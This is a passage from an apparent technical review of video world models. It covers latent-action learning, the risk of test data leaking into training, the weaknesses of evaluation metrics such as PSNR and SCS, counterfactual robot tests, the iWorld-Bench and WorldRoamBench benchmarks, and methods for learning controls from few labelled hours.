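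Their remedy ties each code to its visible effect. A separate video network, which they leave unchanged, describes every frame $i$ with a list of features $s_i$. For a clip of $K$ steps, the average change in these features is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(s_{i+1}-s_i) = \frac{s_K - s_0}{K}$$

A small network $h$ maps the clip's average code $\bar z$ into the same feature space as $\tau$, and an extra loss, $1 - \cos(h(\bar z), \tau)$, trains the output to point in the same direction as $\tau$. Walking forward should change the features in a similar way in a forest and in a city, so the two clips should get similar codes. Because $\tau$ is the sum of the feature changes between consecutive frames, it equals the difference between the features of the last frame and the first. A clip in which someone steps forward and then back therefore gives almost no guidance, though such movement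 is probably uncommon in clips of about a second.

With this extra loss, the classifier scored 0.81 on first-person clips and 0.63 on third-person ones. The codes still lose meaning when the viewpoint changes, but they remain more useful than AdaWorld's. The team then adapted the world models, including one with no latent-action pretraining, to first-person game controls using different amounts of labelled video. They measured how well each model followed actions by the error in the camera's path.

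| Test | Error | No latent actions | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled video (about a minute) | Position | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| | Rotation | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 50 labelled videos (about two hours) | Position | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| | Rotation | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50 labelled videos, unfamiliar scenes | Position | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| | Rotation | 1.23 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

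Latent actions help most when labels are scarce. With a minute of labelled video, both latent-action models have about half the error of the model without latent actions. Olaf-World's advantage over AdaWorld is also clearest with a minute of labels, at least for rotation, and mostly disappears with two hours of labelled first-person video. In third-person video the advantage persists, with errors about 40% lower than AdaWorld's even with two hours of labels.

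The test on unfamiliar scenes used 50 starting images, including paintings and anime. Olaf-World had the lowest errors, but its position error was less than 1% below AdaWorld's, and its rotation error was less than 1% below that of the model without latent actions. Its rotation error was also more than three times as high as in familiar scenes. Jiang and colleagues read these results as evidence of better generalisation, but the margins are too small to be strong evidence. They also report that when a command taken from one clip would have caused a collision in another, the model sometimes wrongly altered or removed the obstacle so that the motion could continue.

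### Latent actions from ordinary web video

Olaf-World learned from rendered scenes and city walks, where most of the change comes from a moving camera. Ordinary web video also contains dancers, cars and people entering rooms. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latent actions can cope with this variety. The team, mostly at Meta, trained a model on a very large collection of YouTube videos. The model predicts the features of the next frame instead of its pixels, and represents each latent action as a continuous code of 128 numbers.

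They compared three ways to limit the code. One adds noise, as described above. Another rewards sparse codes, in which most numbers are close to zero. The last restricts the encoder to a fixed list of up to 32,768 codes (15 bits). The noisy and sparse codes could represent a man walking into a room, but codes from the fixed list produced a vague blob. Even with the longest list, the model didn't predict much better than one with no code. Genie's approach therefore seems to depend on footage with a small set of actions.

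To test whether the codes copied the next frame, Garrido and colleagues joined the start of one video to the end of another. If a code contained the whole next frame, the cut would barely raise the prediction error. The error at least doubled for every type of code, so none of them copied the whole frame, although the largest codes did contain faint traces of the new scene.

The team then tested transfer by inferring codes from one video, applying them to a second, inferring codes again from the result, and applying the new codes to the first video. On clips of human activity, this round trip raised the error by 30% to 34% for the largest continuous codes and by 3% to 7% for discrete ones. Smaller codes transfer more easily between scenes but carry less information. The continuous codes still had lower error after the round trip because they started from much better predictions.

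The codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture. Applying a code from a man walking left to a flying ball made the ball stop and drift left. When two people were in view, only the one standing where the man had been began to walk. This lets motion transfer between very different objects, but it complicates robot control, because the same arm movement looks different from each camera position. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network on labelled robot recordings to translate arm commands into codes. When the network received only the command, the predicted arm stayed still. The translation worked once the network also received the previous frame.

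With this translator, the model could be used for planning. Software proposed 300 sequences of three arm movements, predicted where each would lead, and refined the best ones over 15 rounds. The table shows the distance in metres between the planned movement and the one in the real recording. "Large" means the code could carry the most information.

| Type of code | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
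| Sparse | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Discrete | 0.18 | – | 0.14 |

A similar model trained on labelled robot actions had an error of 0.15, and the best labelled model 0.05. Web video therefore taught the model enough about movement to match one labelled model, but not the best. The test was fairly easy because the plans were short, only moved the arm to a position, and never ran on a robot. Adding robot video to the training, still without labels for the latent action model, reduced the error to as low as 0.06. This is some evidence against Pim de Witte's claim that inferring actions from video alone is insufficient, although the translator still needed labelled recordings.

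Garrido and colleagues also found that more video, larger models and longer training each improved predictions on web video when the codes came from the real next frame. For planning, longer training clearly helped, but larger models helped mainly with noisy codes, and more video had no clear effect.

One possible reason, suggested by the team, is that moving an arm to a position is too simple to benefit from richer codes. Another is the training schedule. Each standard run processes about 31 million four-second clips, or roughly 34,000 hours, which is about 1% of the frames in the collection. Adding videos to the pool without training for longer changes which clips the model receives, but not how many. The result shows that a larger pool did not improve this planning test at a fixed amount of training, but not whether training on more of the footage would.

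## Testing a world model in environments it has not seen

The choice of test heavily affects whether extra footage seems to help a world model. If a developer sets aside random clips from a large collection for testing, most will closely resemble clips in the training set, such as footage of the same kitchen filmed by the same person a minute earlier. A model can do well on these clips by memorizing scenes from training.

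### What to hold out

A fair test excludes from training every clip of whatever is meant to be new, whether a site, person, object, game or robot. Splitting by clip does not ensure this. Most participants in the Mecka collection supplied many clips, so almost everyone in a small random test set would also appear in training.

Dong and colleagues tested on clips from a separate recording campaign, with different cameras, sites and participants. About a quarter of the test clips come from types of environment that never occur in training. The rest show new examples of familiar types, which is an easier test. They chose the 150 clips by hand and required the handled objects to be large enough for software to outline accurately. This makes the measurements more reliable but excludes small objects such as screws and needles, so the results may overstate how well a model handles fine work.

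Activities need a similar check. Tran and colleagues searched the written narrations of their first-person training video for the interactions in their converted third-person footage, and found that 28 of them, such as kneading dough, were absent from the first-person video. They also read the narrations that matched, because a narration can mention an object that nobody uses or describe a mimed action.

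### Leakage through the base video model

Footage held out of post-training may still be in the base video model's pretraining data. Outsiders cannot check this for Cosmos 3 because they cannot search the web clips it learned from. If a test clip is among them, the model may recall what happens next instead of predicting it. Similar scenes are less of a problem, since pretraining is meant to learn from them, but they weaken any claim that the test environment was unfamiliar.

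Public test footage carries the greatest risk of overlapping with a model's training data. For part of *iWorld-Bench*, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2026) selected 900 clips from public datasets, 347 of them from RealEstate-10K. They also offer, as training data, the larger pool from which they drew the test videos. A developer who trains on this pool has to remove the test clips and preferably any other footage of the same places.

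Altering the test images makes an exact match with the training data less likely. In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to rearrange objects, change viewpoints and redraw scenes as similar but distinct variants. However, the redrawn scenes still show the same types of place, such as plazas.

Recording new test footage after the base model's release gives stronger protection against leaks into its training data. Developers can also compare models that share a base, as Dong and colleagues do with Cosmos 3. Any leak then helps all of the models, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the later training, even if the scores themselves are too high.

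### What the measures compare

Few world models can output the positions of their objects, so most tests use the generated pixels. Higher scores are better for PSNR, SSIM and SCS, while lower scores are better for LPIPS and FVD.

| Measure | What it compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Pixel values in each predicted and real frame | A small object in the wrong place |
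| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local brightness, contrast and structure in each frame | A hand that closes beside a cup instead of around it |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual similarity) | Features that a neural network extracts from each frame | A sharp, realistic view from slightly the wrong position |
| FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) | Statistics of a set of generated videos and a set of real ones | Realistic videos that belong to different actions |
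| SCS (Structural Consistency Score) | Outlines of tracked objects or hands | A cup with the wrong colour |
| Human preference | Two generated videos, side by side | A mistake that both videos contain |
| Action recovery | The given action and the action inferred from the output | An arm that follows its command straight through a cup |
| Policy agreement | A robot controller's results in the model and in reality | Errors that cancel out |

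FVD does not compare each generated video with its real counterpart. A model could therefore produce every correct video, assign each one to the wrong action, and still get a perfect score.

Some measures even give unrealistic video higher scores than real video. *CtrlWAM* (2026), which introduces a model that predicts both video and robot actions, reports photometric consistency, a measure of how steady surfaces look over time. The real recordings score 0.423, while three fine-tuned models score between 0.474 and 0.478. The measure can favour motion that is smoother than in reality.

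Human raters can judge generated videos that have no real recording to compare against. For DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues edited the backgrounds of some test images and asked 12 volunteers to compare pairs of videos for physical correctness and action following. A high win rate shows that one model is better than another, but both may still be wrong.

### How a wrong object can get a good score

PSNR is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

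$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Suppose a cup covers 1% of the frame, and the real video shows a hand lifting it. Model A draws everything else perfectly but leaves the cup on the table. Its frame is wrong where the cup is and where it should be, which is 2% of the pixels. Model B lifts the cup correctly but makes the whole picture slightly too bright.

| Model | Pixel error | MSE | PSNR |
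|---|---|---|---|
| A: cup left on the table | 0.3 in 2% of pixels | 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 | 27.4 dB |
| B: cup lifted, picture too bright | 0.05 in every pixel | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 26.0 dB |

Model A has the higher PSNR, although only Model B predicted what the action did. Dong and colleagues show a real case in which their best model placed a person's hands almost exactly right but drew the paper the person was folding in the wrong shape throughout.

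One remedy is to measure the important regions separately. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) calculates PSNR for the robot's arm and for objects that move. An object counts as moving if its centre shifts by at least a quarter of the square root of its initial area. For a cup that initially covers 1,600 pixels, the threshold is 10 pixels.

### Structural Consistency Score

Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Walk through Paintings*, introduced SCS because two predictions can look equally similar to the real video while following the action very differently. The real and predicted videos start from the same frame. Someone marks an object in that frame, with a few clicks or a text description, and tracking software outlines it in every later frame of both videos. For each frame, the score divides the area that the two outlines share by the total area they cover. SCS is the average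 over $N$ objects and $T$ frames:

$$\text{SCS} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|P_{t,j}\cap R_{t,j}|}{|P_{t,j}\cup R_{t,j}|}$$

where $P_{t,j}$ is the predicted outline of object $j$ in frame $t$, and $R_{t,j}$ is the real one.

Suppose a mug's outline is a square of 40 by 40 pixels, and the model draws it 10 pixels too far to the right. The real and predicted outlines share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the score for this frame is 0.6. The same shift for a sheet of paper 200 pixels square gives 38,000 / 42,000, or about 0.90. The same shift therefore lowers SCS more for small objects. In the earlier example, Model A would score 0 for the cup if the cup's real and predicted positions did not overlap, and Model B would score 1.

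Tracking errors keep the SCS of even a perfect prediction slightly below 1. SCS also compares each prediction with only one real outcome, so it penalises a prediction in which a ball bounces plausibly but in a different direction from the real one. This problem is worse in longer clips, which have more plausible futures.

SCS also depends on which regions a team tracks. Dong and colleagues score hands and handled objects separately, since accurate hands would otherwise hide errors in the objects. *Momentum* (2026) separates lasting structures, such as roads and buildings, from moving things, such as vehicles and people. It also merges all objects in a category into a single outline, so two similar cars could swap places without lowering the score. For these reasons, SCS values from different papers are seldom comparable.

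### Recovering the action

A more direct test of action following is to infer the action from the generated video and compare it with the command. MIRA's developers used a classifier to infer key presses from their Rocket League model's videos. For walking and looking around, WorldRoamBench estimates the camera's position throughout the video and infers one command from every four frames.

Many benchmarks compare only the camera's overall path, which may look about right even if the model fails to respond to a key press and then overcorrects. WorldRoamBench therefore reports both the accuracy of the path and how often the movement matches the command. Genie 3 scored 88.8 out of 100 for its path in first-person tests, but its movement matched the exact command only 62.0% of the time. Part of this gap comes from extra movement, such as turning slightly while walking forward. Counting a match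 whenever at least one part of the command is right raises the figure to 78.1%.

Neither score measures how the action affects the world. *WorldExam* (2026) measures that separately by checking whether a character rises and falls with the terrain. The terrain score is zero if the character did not follow the command. WorldRoamBench instead drops such cases from its physics scores, so each model's score is computed from a different set of cases.

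### Agreement with real robots

Developers can test a world model meant for evaluating robot controllers by running the same controllers in the model and on a real robot, then comparing the results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) did this for four tasks, including grasping a mug and routing a rope. Scores in the model correlated with real-world scores at 0.85 to 0.99. The model's scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks, but they still ranked the controllers well.

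This is strong evidence that the model is useful for those tasks, but not that it generalises, because the 20 starting arrangements for each task came from the same distribution as the world model's training data.

1X, a maker of humanoid robots, measures how often its world model correctly predicts whether an attempt will succeed. It estimates that a model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two controllers 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. A model that is often wrong about individual attempts can therefore still be useful for choosing between controllers. 1X also reports that its model does poorly with objects missing from the training data. For example, when the model had been trained on little footage of an air fryer, it predicted that pulling the tray would drag the whole appliance off the counter.

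Dong and colleagues object that such results combine errors in perception, body movement, object movement and the controller. When the correlation is poor, it is unclear which part failed. Even when it is good, a weakness can go unnoticed if the chosen tasks never test for it.

### Counterfactual tests

In recordings of skilled work, the situation largely determines the action. If the action is always some function of the situation, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, then throughout the recordings

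$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

A model can ignore the action and still predict every recording as well as possible. Testing on new rooms or people does not reveal this if the new demonstrators also behave sensibly.

A counterfactual test keeps the starting frame and changes the action to one that demonstrators rarely or never take. The DreamDojo tests, for instance, include patting a toy and reaching for an object but missing it. A model that ignores the action input will show the usual successful outcome instead.

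To test world models on actions that fail, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations by loosening the grip, releasing the object early, tilting the wrist or overshooting the target. Some altered actions still succeed, so they ran them in a simulator to confirm which ones failed. One of the models they tested, Cosmos Policy, also predicts a value for how well a task will go. On one set of tasks, it gave 79% of 484 confirmed failures a value above 0.5, the team's threshold for success.

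The model could barely tell successes from failures. It rated a random success above a random failure with probability 0.497, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the original demonstrations were in its training data, so unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the result.

Counting only optimistic errors can be misleading. On a different set of tasks, the same model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures. A good counterfactual test therefore needs both successful and failed actions.

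Predicted video can have the same problem. For another model, Ctrl-World, the team compared the predicted final frames with recordings of successful and failed attempts. In 27 of 30 failed attempts, the prediction was closer to the recording of a success.

Fine-tuning Cosmos Policy on the altered demonstrations and their real outcomes reduced the share of overrated failures on the first set of tasks to 30% and raised the chance of ranking a success above a failure to 0.743. But the model then wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successes, compared with 31% after the same amount of fine-tuning on the ordinary data.

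Some counterfactual tests need no recording of the correct outcome. In *SplatWAM* (2026), a gripper pushed into a table must stop at the surface, and a gripper that receives no command must stay within 20 pixels of where it started. A frozen video would pass the second test, so a gripper commanded to move toward the camera must also look at least 10% larger.

Objects need checking too, because a model can show the arm missing as commanded and still get the rest of the scene wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026), which presents another robot world model, shows examples in which comparison models made an object vanish or duplicate after a missed grasp. In those examples, the paper's final model left the object on the table.

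### iWorld-Bench

iWorld-Bench is a large public benchmark of how well models follow movement commands. Its pool of 330,000 clips combines 12 existing datasets with 100,000 clips from driving and flying through simulated cities and other outdoor scenes. From this pool, Fang and colleagues selected 2,100 videos and created 4,900 test samples:

- 4,000 test movement commands at four levels of difficulty, from a single movement to combinations such as walking diagonally while turning the camera.
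- 700 ask a model to follow a recorded camera path.
- 200 test memory by sending the camera out and back.

A shared code translates each command into text, key presses or camera positions, depending on what a model accepts, so the team could compare 14 models, including ordinary video generators that take only text.

Tencent's HY-World 1.5 had the highest average score, 0.787 out of 1, and the highest accuracy in following movement directions, 0.747. Its base model, the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5, scored 0.684 on direction when steered by text. Fang and colleagues conclude that training for camera control makes models follow paths better, but their results are mixed. AC3D scored slightly lower on direction than its base model (0.579 against 0.595), although it retraced its path better in the memory test.

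The average score is a poor measure of control. It gives equal weight to picture quality, path following and memory. Half of the path-following score measures only smoothness, on which every model scored above 0.95, so accuracy in following directions makes up a sixth of the total. One of the two memory measures compares frames from the outward and return journeys, so a model that never moved would get a perfect score on it.

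### WorldRoamBench

WorldRoamBench is a stronger test of current systems because it includes leading commercial models, runs for up to a minute and checks physical interactions. Of its 1,006 cases, 648 test action following, 211 test memory and 147 test physics. To test memory, it reconstructs the scene in 3D once from the outward journey and once from the return, then compares the two reconstructions. This reduces the penalty for returning to a slightly different spot. The table gives first-person scores out of 100 for six of the 12 models.

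| Model | Overall | Actions | Picture | Physics | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google) | 70.3 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Lyra 2.0 (Nvidia) | 69.6 | 90.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 68.5 | 88.2 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | 64.0 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 40.4 | 62.0 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 (Ant Group) | 63.9 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 (Skywork) | 60.3 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 25.6 | 55.8 |

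The models that follow commands best are often poor at predicting consequences. On mechanics, which covers collisions, passing through objects, deformation and gravity, Genie 3 scored 61.5 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while every open model scored below 8. HY-World 1.5, which ranked first on iWorld-Bench, usually moves the camera where the user sends it even when a wall is in the way, and it scored zero on mechanics.

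Performance also falls in longer tests. The average overall score dropped from 63.2 in tests of up to 15 seconds to 54.0 in those lasting more than 30 seconds. Memory scores fell the most, with Genie 3's dropping from 80.1 to 61.8 and HY-World 1.5's from 77.2 to 38.1.

Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Xu and colleagues tested first-person physics on only 76 cases. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Happy Oyster came first in the third-person tests, scoring 70.7 to Genie 3's 61.9. The benchmark dates from June 2026, so it does not include Genie 4.

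iWorld-Bench and WorldRoamBench both use action sequences fixed in advance, whereas a person would change course after seeing a closed door. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, PlayWorld, in which an agent adapts its actions to what the model shows. The first two benchmarks also test only walking and looking around, which are much simpler than handling objects. A high score on either is evidence that a model can move a camera through a new scene, but little evidence that it could predict a hand opening a jar there.

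## Learning control from few labelled hours and carrying it to new scenes

Walking and looking around are also the controls that developers have taught with the fewest labels. Developers usually pretrain the model on unlabelled video, then post-train it on a smaller labelled set. Some instead mix both kinds of footage in one stage and use a placeholder wherever the action label is missing.

### Why a few labels can be enough

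A model trained without actions learns a mixture of everything the agent might have done:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid \mathcal{H}_t)=\sum_a p(a\mid \mathcal{H}_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid \mathcal{H}_t,a)$$

Each term in the mixture multiplies the probability of an action in this situation by the probability of the next observation given that action. At a junction in a driving video, the mixture contains a left turn, a right turn and driving straight on, and a well-trained model can already generate all three. The model needs labels only to learn which command selects which outcome. There are six ways to match three commands to three outcomes, so a few labelled clips could be enough to find the right one, though learning to generate the changing view of the street takes far more footage.

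The argument fails if the outcome never occurs in the unlabelled video. If no car in the footage reverses, for example, the mixture contains no reversing for a command to select. The argument also depends on a command having the same effect everywhere. In Rocket League, the W key has different effects on the ground and in the air, so a model given labels only from the ground would learn the wrong effect for W in the air.

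The labelled clips also need to show different actions in similar situations. If every driver brakes at a red light, the model cannot learn to separate the effect of the brake from the effect of the light. Finally, long second-stage training on a narrow labelled set may make every scene look more like that set, undoing what the model learned in the first stage.

### Dreamer 4: labels for 4% of the footage

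*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) provides the most direct test of how many labels a model needs. Its model, Dreamer 4, has 2 billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI's contractors recorded for VPT. All of that play is labelled, so the team could hide any number of labels.

They trained each version of the model on all the video, but with the actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. A learned placeholder replaced the missing actions. The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset instead of a random sample, so they covered fewer players and worlds, which made the test harder.

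Each version then predicted 16 frames (0.8 seconds) of unseen play from the player's real inputs. Hafner and colleagues compared the predictions with the real frames and placed each score on a scale from no labels to full labelling:

$$\text{share of the gain}=\frac{q_n-q_0}{q_{\text{all}}-q_0}$$

where $q_n$ is the quality with $n$ labelled hours.

| Labelled hours | Share of the footage | Share of the gain, PSNR | Share of the gain, SSIM |
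|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that a model can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled video of the same game. The evidence is weaker for rare or delicate commands. Turning the view changes almost every pixel while placing a block changes few, so a model could achieve most of the gain in PSNR and SSIM by learning to walk and look around.

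The team ran a more demanding test only on a model trained with the full set of labels. A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. An agent that practised only inside Dreamer 4 later found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games, so the fully labelled model's predictions were good enough to learn from. It is unknown whether a model trained with 100 labelled hours would support the same tasks.

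### Labels from one part of the game

Minecraft's three dimensions look very different. The Overworld contains forests, deserts and oceans, the Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on video from all three but provided action labels only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, the model still achieved 76% of the PSNR gain and 80% of the SSIM gain from full labelling.

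The model had therefore learned what the controls do in places where it had never been given the player's inputs. The experiment is cleaner than most tests of transfer because Dreamer 4 learned from Minecraft footage alone, without a base video model that might have been trained on web video of the Nether.

But the model needed the unlabelled video of the new places. In an earlier experiment, it trained without any Nether footage and made poor predictions from Nether starting frames. The controls are also the same in all three dimensions. The result is good evidence that labels can carry over to new scenery within one game if the model has trained on video of that scenery, but it does not show whether they carry over to new rules or a new body.

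### Matrix-Game: the same recipe at larger scale

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied the two stages one after the other in *Matrix-Game*. Their 17-billion-parameter model, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, started as HunyuanVideo, a general video generator. They filtered about 6,000 hours of Minecraft video down to 2,700 and trained the model on those without actions, then continued on the best 870 hours, chosen for steady camera movement and a clear picture.

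The team added an input for actions only after that. The labelled set contained just over 1,000 hours of short clips, and the team later expanded it to about 1,200 hours of longer ones. Some of the footage came from software agents that explored Minecraft while a program logged their inputs, and the rest came from scripted scenes in Unreal Engine. There was more than one labelled hour for every three unlabelled, so labels were not especially scarce.

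To measure control, the team used VPT's inverse dynamics model to infer the commands from the generated video.

| Model | Keyboard score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| MineWorld | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Matrix-Game | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The improvement in mouse control is large, but its cause is unclear. Matrix-Game is many times larger than the 1.2-billion-parameter MineWorld and was trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a version trained without the unlabelled stage, so readers cannot tell how much the 2,700 hours contributed.

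They also tested the model in eight kinds of landscape, including deserts, icy plains and mushroom fields, and describe this as generalisation. But they had balanced the final labelled data across the same eight kinds, so the test shows that control is reliable across familiar landscapes. In rare landscapes, the model sometimes lost control or consistency, which they attribute to a lack of data.

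### Adding controls to a base video model

A developer can skip the first stage by taking a base video model that somebody else has trained. Bagchi and colleagues designed a method for this, called EgoWM, that works with very different models. Every diffusion model needs to know how noisy its current input is, and it uses that information to adjust its internal features in each block of the network. EgoWM adds the action to the same signal:

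$$(\text{scale},\ \text{shift},\ \text{gate})_i = F_i(z_\sigma + z_a)$$

Here $z_\sigma$ represents the noise level and $z_a$ the action, and $F_i$ is the layer that block $i$ already uses for this purpose. The only new parts are small layers that turn an action into $z_a$. The team also fine-tunes the base model, but at a tenth of the learning rate.

EgoWM aligns actions with video latents in time. If the base model compresses four frames into one latent, EgoWM also compresses the four matching actions, so each latent receives its own action summary. Using a single summary for the whole clip instead lowered the Structural Consistency Score (SCS) for humanoid robot navigation from 27.0 to 14.9 on a 100-point scale.

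The team isolated the contribution of web video by training two copies of a model on the same humanoid recordings, one starting from the pretrained weights of Stable Video Diffusion and the other from scratch. After two frames, the pretrained copy had an SCS of 75.6 and the other had 69.7. After 16 frames, their scores were 34.4 and 21.6. Pretraining helped more as the model predicted further ahead, probably because a moving camera reveals more of the scene that the first frame did not show.

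Even with pretraining, the model struggled in new places. In another test, the team trained it only on recordings from an urban campus and tested it in residential suburbs, where its SCS after 16 frames was 29.7. A version whose labelled data also included the suburban recordings and a third dataset scored 55.2, though part of the difference may come from the amount of labelled data.

Bagchi and colleagues also started from paintings. When they gave the model a painted room and a series of movements, the view travelled through the room in the style of the painting. When they replayed the joint movements of a real humanoid, a robot arm reached for a painted apple. There are no real recordings of these events to compare with, so the team could only show examples.

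In the failed examples, some grasps are physically wrong, and people or walls change or vanish when the camera turns quickly toward areas outside the painting. Sometimes the painting turns into a realistic scene, which is the kind of damage that narrow labelled data can do. The base models were almost certainly trained on web video that included paintings, so the successes mainly show that fine-tuning preserved much of what the models could already generate.

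### Controls that the base model already has

A large enough video generator may already respond to some commands. *H3-World* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter generator. Each command is a short text instruction with one clause for the character and one for the camera, and it can directly affect only its own short interval of video. Teaching the model to use these instructions took 7,872 gameplay clips, about 11 hours in total, and added weights equal to 0.2% of the model's size.

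The team compared H3-World with the original generator by measuring how far the picture moved sideways. When given a single instruction to pan the camera for the whole clip, the two responded almost equally, with a gap between left and right pans of 301.8 for the original and 300.5 for H3-World.

A pan that changed direction partway through gave a very different result. In the table, positive numbers mean a pan to the left.

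| Model | While the command was "left" | After it changed to "right" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3, one instruction for the clip | 0.0 | −17.3 |
| H3-World | +52.7 | −106.0 |

The model could already generate camera pans, so the 11 hours of gameplay mostly taught it when to pan. This is the clearest evidence that a base model can supply the breadth that its developers attribute to the labelled data, although a camera pan is probably the easiest case.

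Chen and colleagues also tested H3-World on a combination of commands absent from its training clips. The model's nine character commands and sixteen camera commands form 135 valid pairs, of which 83 occur in those clips. From the other 52, the team chose walking forward while the camera pans and tilts. The model followed both commands, starting from a game frame and from an image in another style. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair and is shown through examples. The team acknowledges that measuring reliability would take a more systematic test across actions, scenes and random seeds.

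H3-World also generates each clip all at once from a schedule of commands. A user cannot yet change the commands partway through, so the model is not fully interactive.

### From a racing game to real streets

Real video is the hardest to label, so developers want models to learn controls from a game and apply them to real scenes. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From Virtual Games to Real-World Play*, did this with a model called RealPlay. They fine-tuned the video generator CogVideoX on a mix of labelled game clips and unlabelled real ones. The 80,000 game clips come from the racing game *Forza Horizon 5*, and each is labelled "move forward", "turn left" or "turn right". The real clips show vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, with 18,000 clips of each, and their action input is all zeros.

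Video generators often train with the instructions removed from a random share of clips, so that they learn to work with or without instructions. Sun and colleagues suggest that RealPlay works for the same reason, except that the clips without instructions are the real footage instead of a random share. The game looks realistic and its cars move somewhat like real traffic, so the network can apply what it learns about a command to both game and real footage.

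Human raters judged whether the videos followed random sequences of three commands.

| Model | Commands followed |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary video generators, given text | 27% to 34% |
| CogVideoX trained on real video with latent-action labels | 36% |
| CogVideoX trained on real video with human labels | 59% |
| RealPlay | 90% |

The team concludes from the first row that ordinary generators have some control. But if the raters scored each command separately, a model that always moved straight ahead would be right about a third of the time. The comparison with human labels also favours RealPlay, because annotators kept only the clearest fifth of the real clips, roughly 11,000, while RealPlay had 80,000 exact labels from the game. The result shows that plentiful game labels can beat scarce real ones, but not that a single game label is as useful as a real one.

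A second experiment, on bicycles, shows what the unlabelled footage contributes.

| Training footage | Commands followed |
|---|---|
| Game only | 0% |
| Game and real bicycles | 72.5% |
| Game, real bicycles and real vehicles | 78.4% |
| Game, real bicycles, vehicles and pedestrians | 91.7% |

With game footage alone, the bicycle gradually turned into a game-style car. As with the Nether in Dreamer 4, control carried over to a new subject only when the model had trained on unlabelled video of it. Adding video of vehicles and pedestrians then helped with bicycles, perhaps because all three turn in similar ways, though it also increased the total amount of real footage.

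Real cars, the closest match to the labelled footage, had the lowest success rate, 83.3%, while pedestrians had the highest, 95.0%. The team points out that pedestrians move much more within the picture, which gives the network a clearer pattern to learn. Raters may also find large turns easier to recognise.

RealPlay succeeded with three commands and three kinds of road user, all of which appear in its real footage. Sun and colleagues did not test anything absent from that footage, such as a rider on a horse. They found that in scenes without a central subject, the commands moved the camera instead, so at least part of what RealPlay carries over from the game is camera control. In the training clips, the camera follows the subject, which makes steering a bicycle look much like turning the view.

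### Choosing which actions to learn from

Labelling actions in a simulator takes almost no effort, so the harder problem is choosing useful examples. *OnlineWM* starts with HY-World 1.5, Tencent's general world model, and trains it while 32 copies of Minecraft run alongside. The simulator runs eight random action sequences from one moment in each copy and records the outcomes. The system then measures how badly the current model predicts each one.

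The system separates the difficulty of the scene from the difficulty of the action, then pairs hard scenes with easier actions and easy scenes with harder ones. It does this instead of simply training on the worst predictions, which made training unstable in a separate trial and gave worse results than choosing at random.

The training also uses the outcomes of actions the system did not choose. An extra loss pulls the prediction toward the real outcome of the chosen action and pushes it away from the most similar-looking alternative. Both outcomes start from the same moment, so the network can tell them apart only by using the action. This addresses the problem that when drivers always brake at red lights, the network can predict what happens from the scene and ignore the action. Ordinary recordings can't be used for this loss because they contain only one outcome for each moment.

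The table shows the share of steps at which the video matched both the movement command and the view command in difficult Minecraft scenes not used for training.

| Training | Both commands matched |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 24.0% |
| Random actions | 35.6% |
| Chosen actions | 39.3% |
| Chosen actions and the extra loss | 42.5% |

More than half of the gain came from random simulator data. Even the full method missed one or both parts of the command in most steps, though the commands changed faster than in training.

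The team then started the model from ordinary images, without further training. In the selected scenes they show, the camera followed commands more closely than before the Minecraft training, especially commands to look up, which are rare in the starting model's data. They report no average over a test set. HY-World 1.5 could already draw ordinary scenes, so it only needed to learn better control from Minecraft.

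All 45 of the simulator's action combinations are movements and camera turns. These should be the easiest controls to carry over to new scenes, because turning left shifts the picture to the right in a cave, a street or a painting. Web video also contains many examples of moving cameras. Opening a door should be harder to carry over, because the result depends on how the particular door is hinged and whether it is locked.

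### Shooter controls in invented scenes

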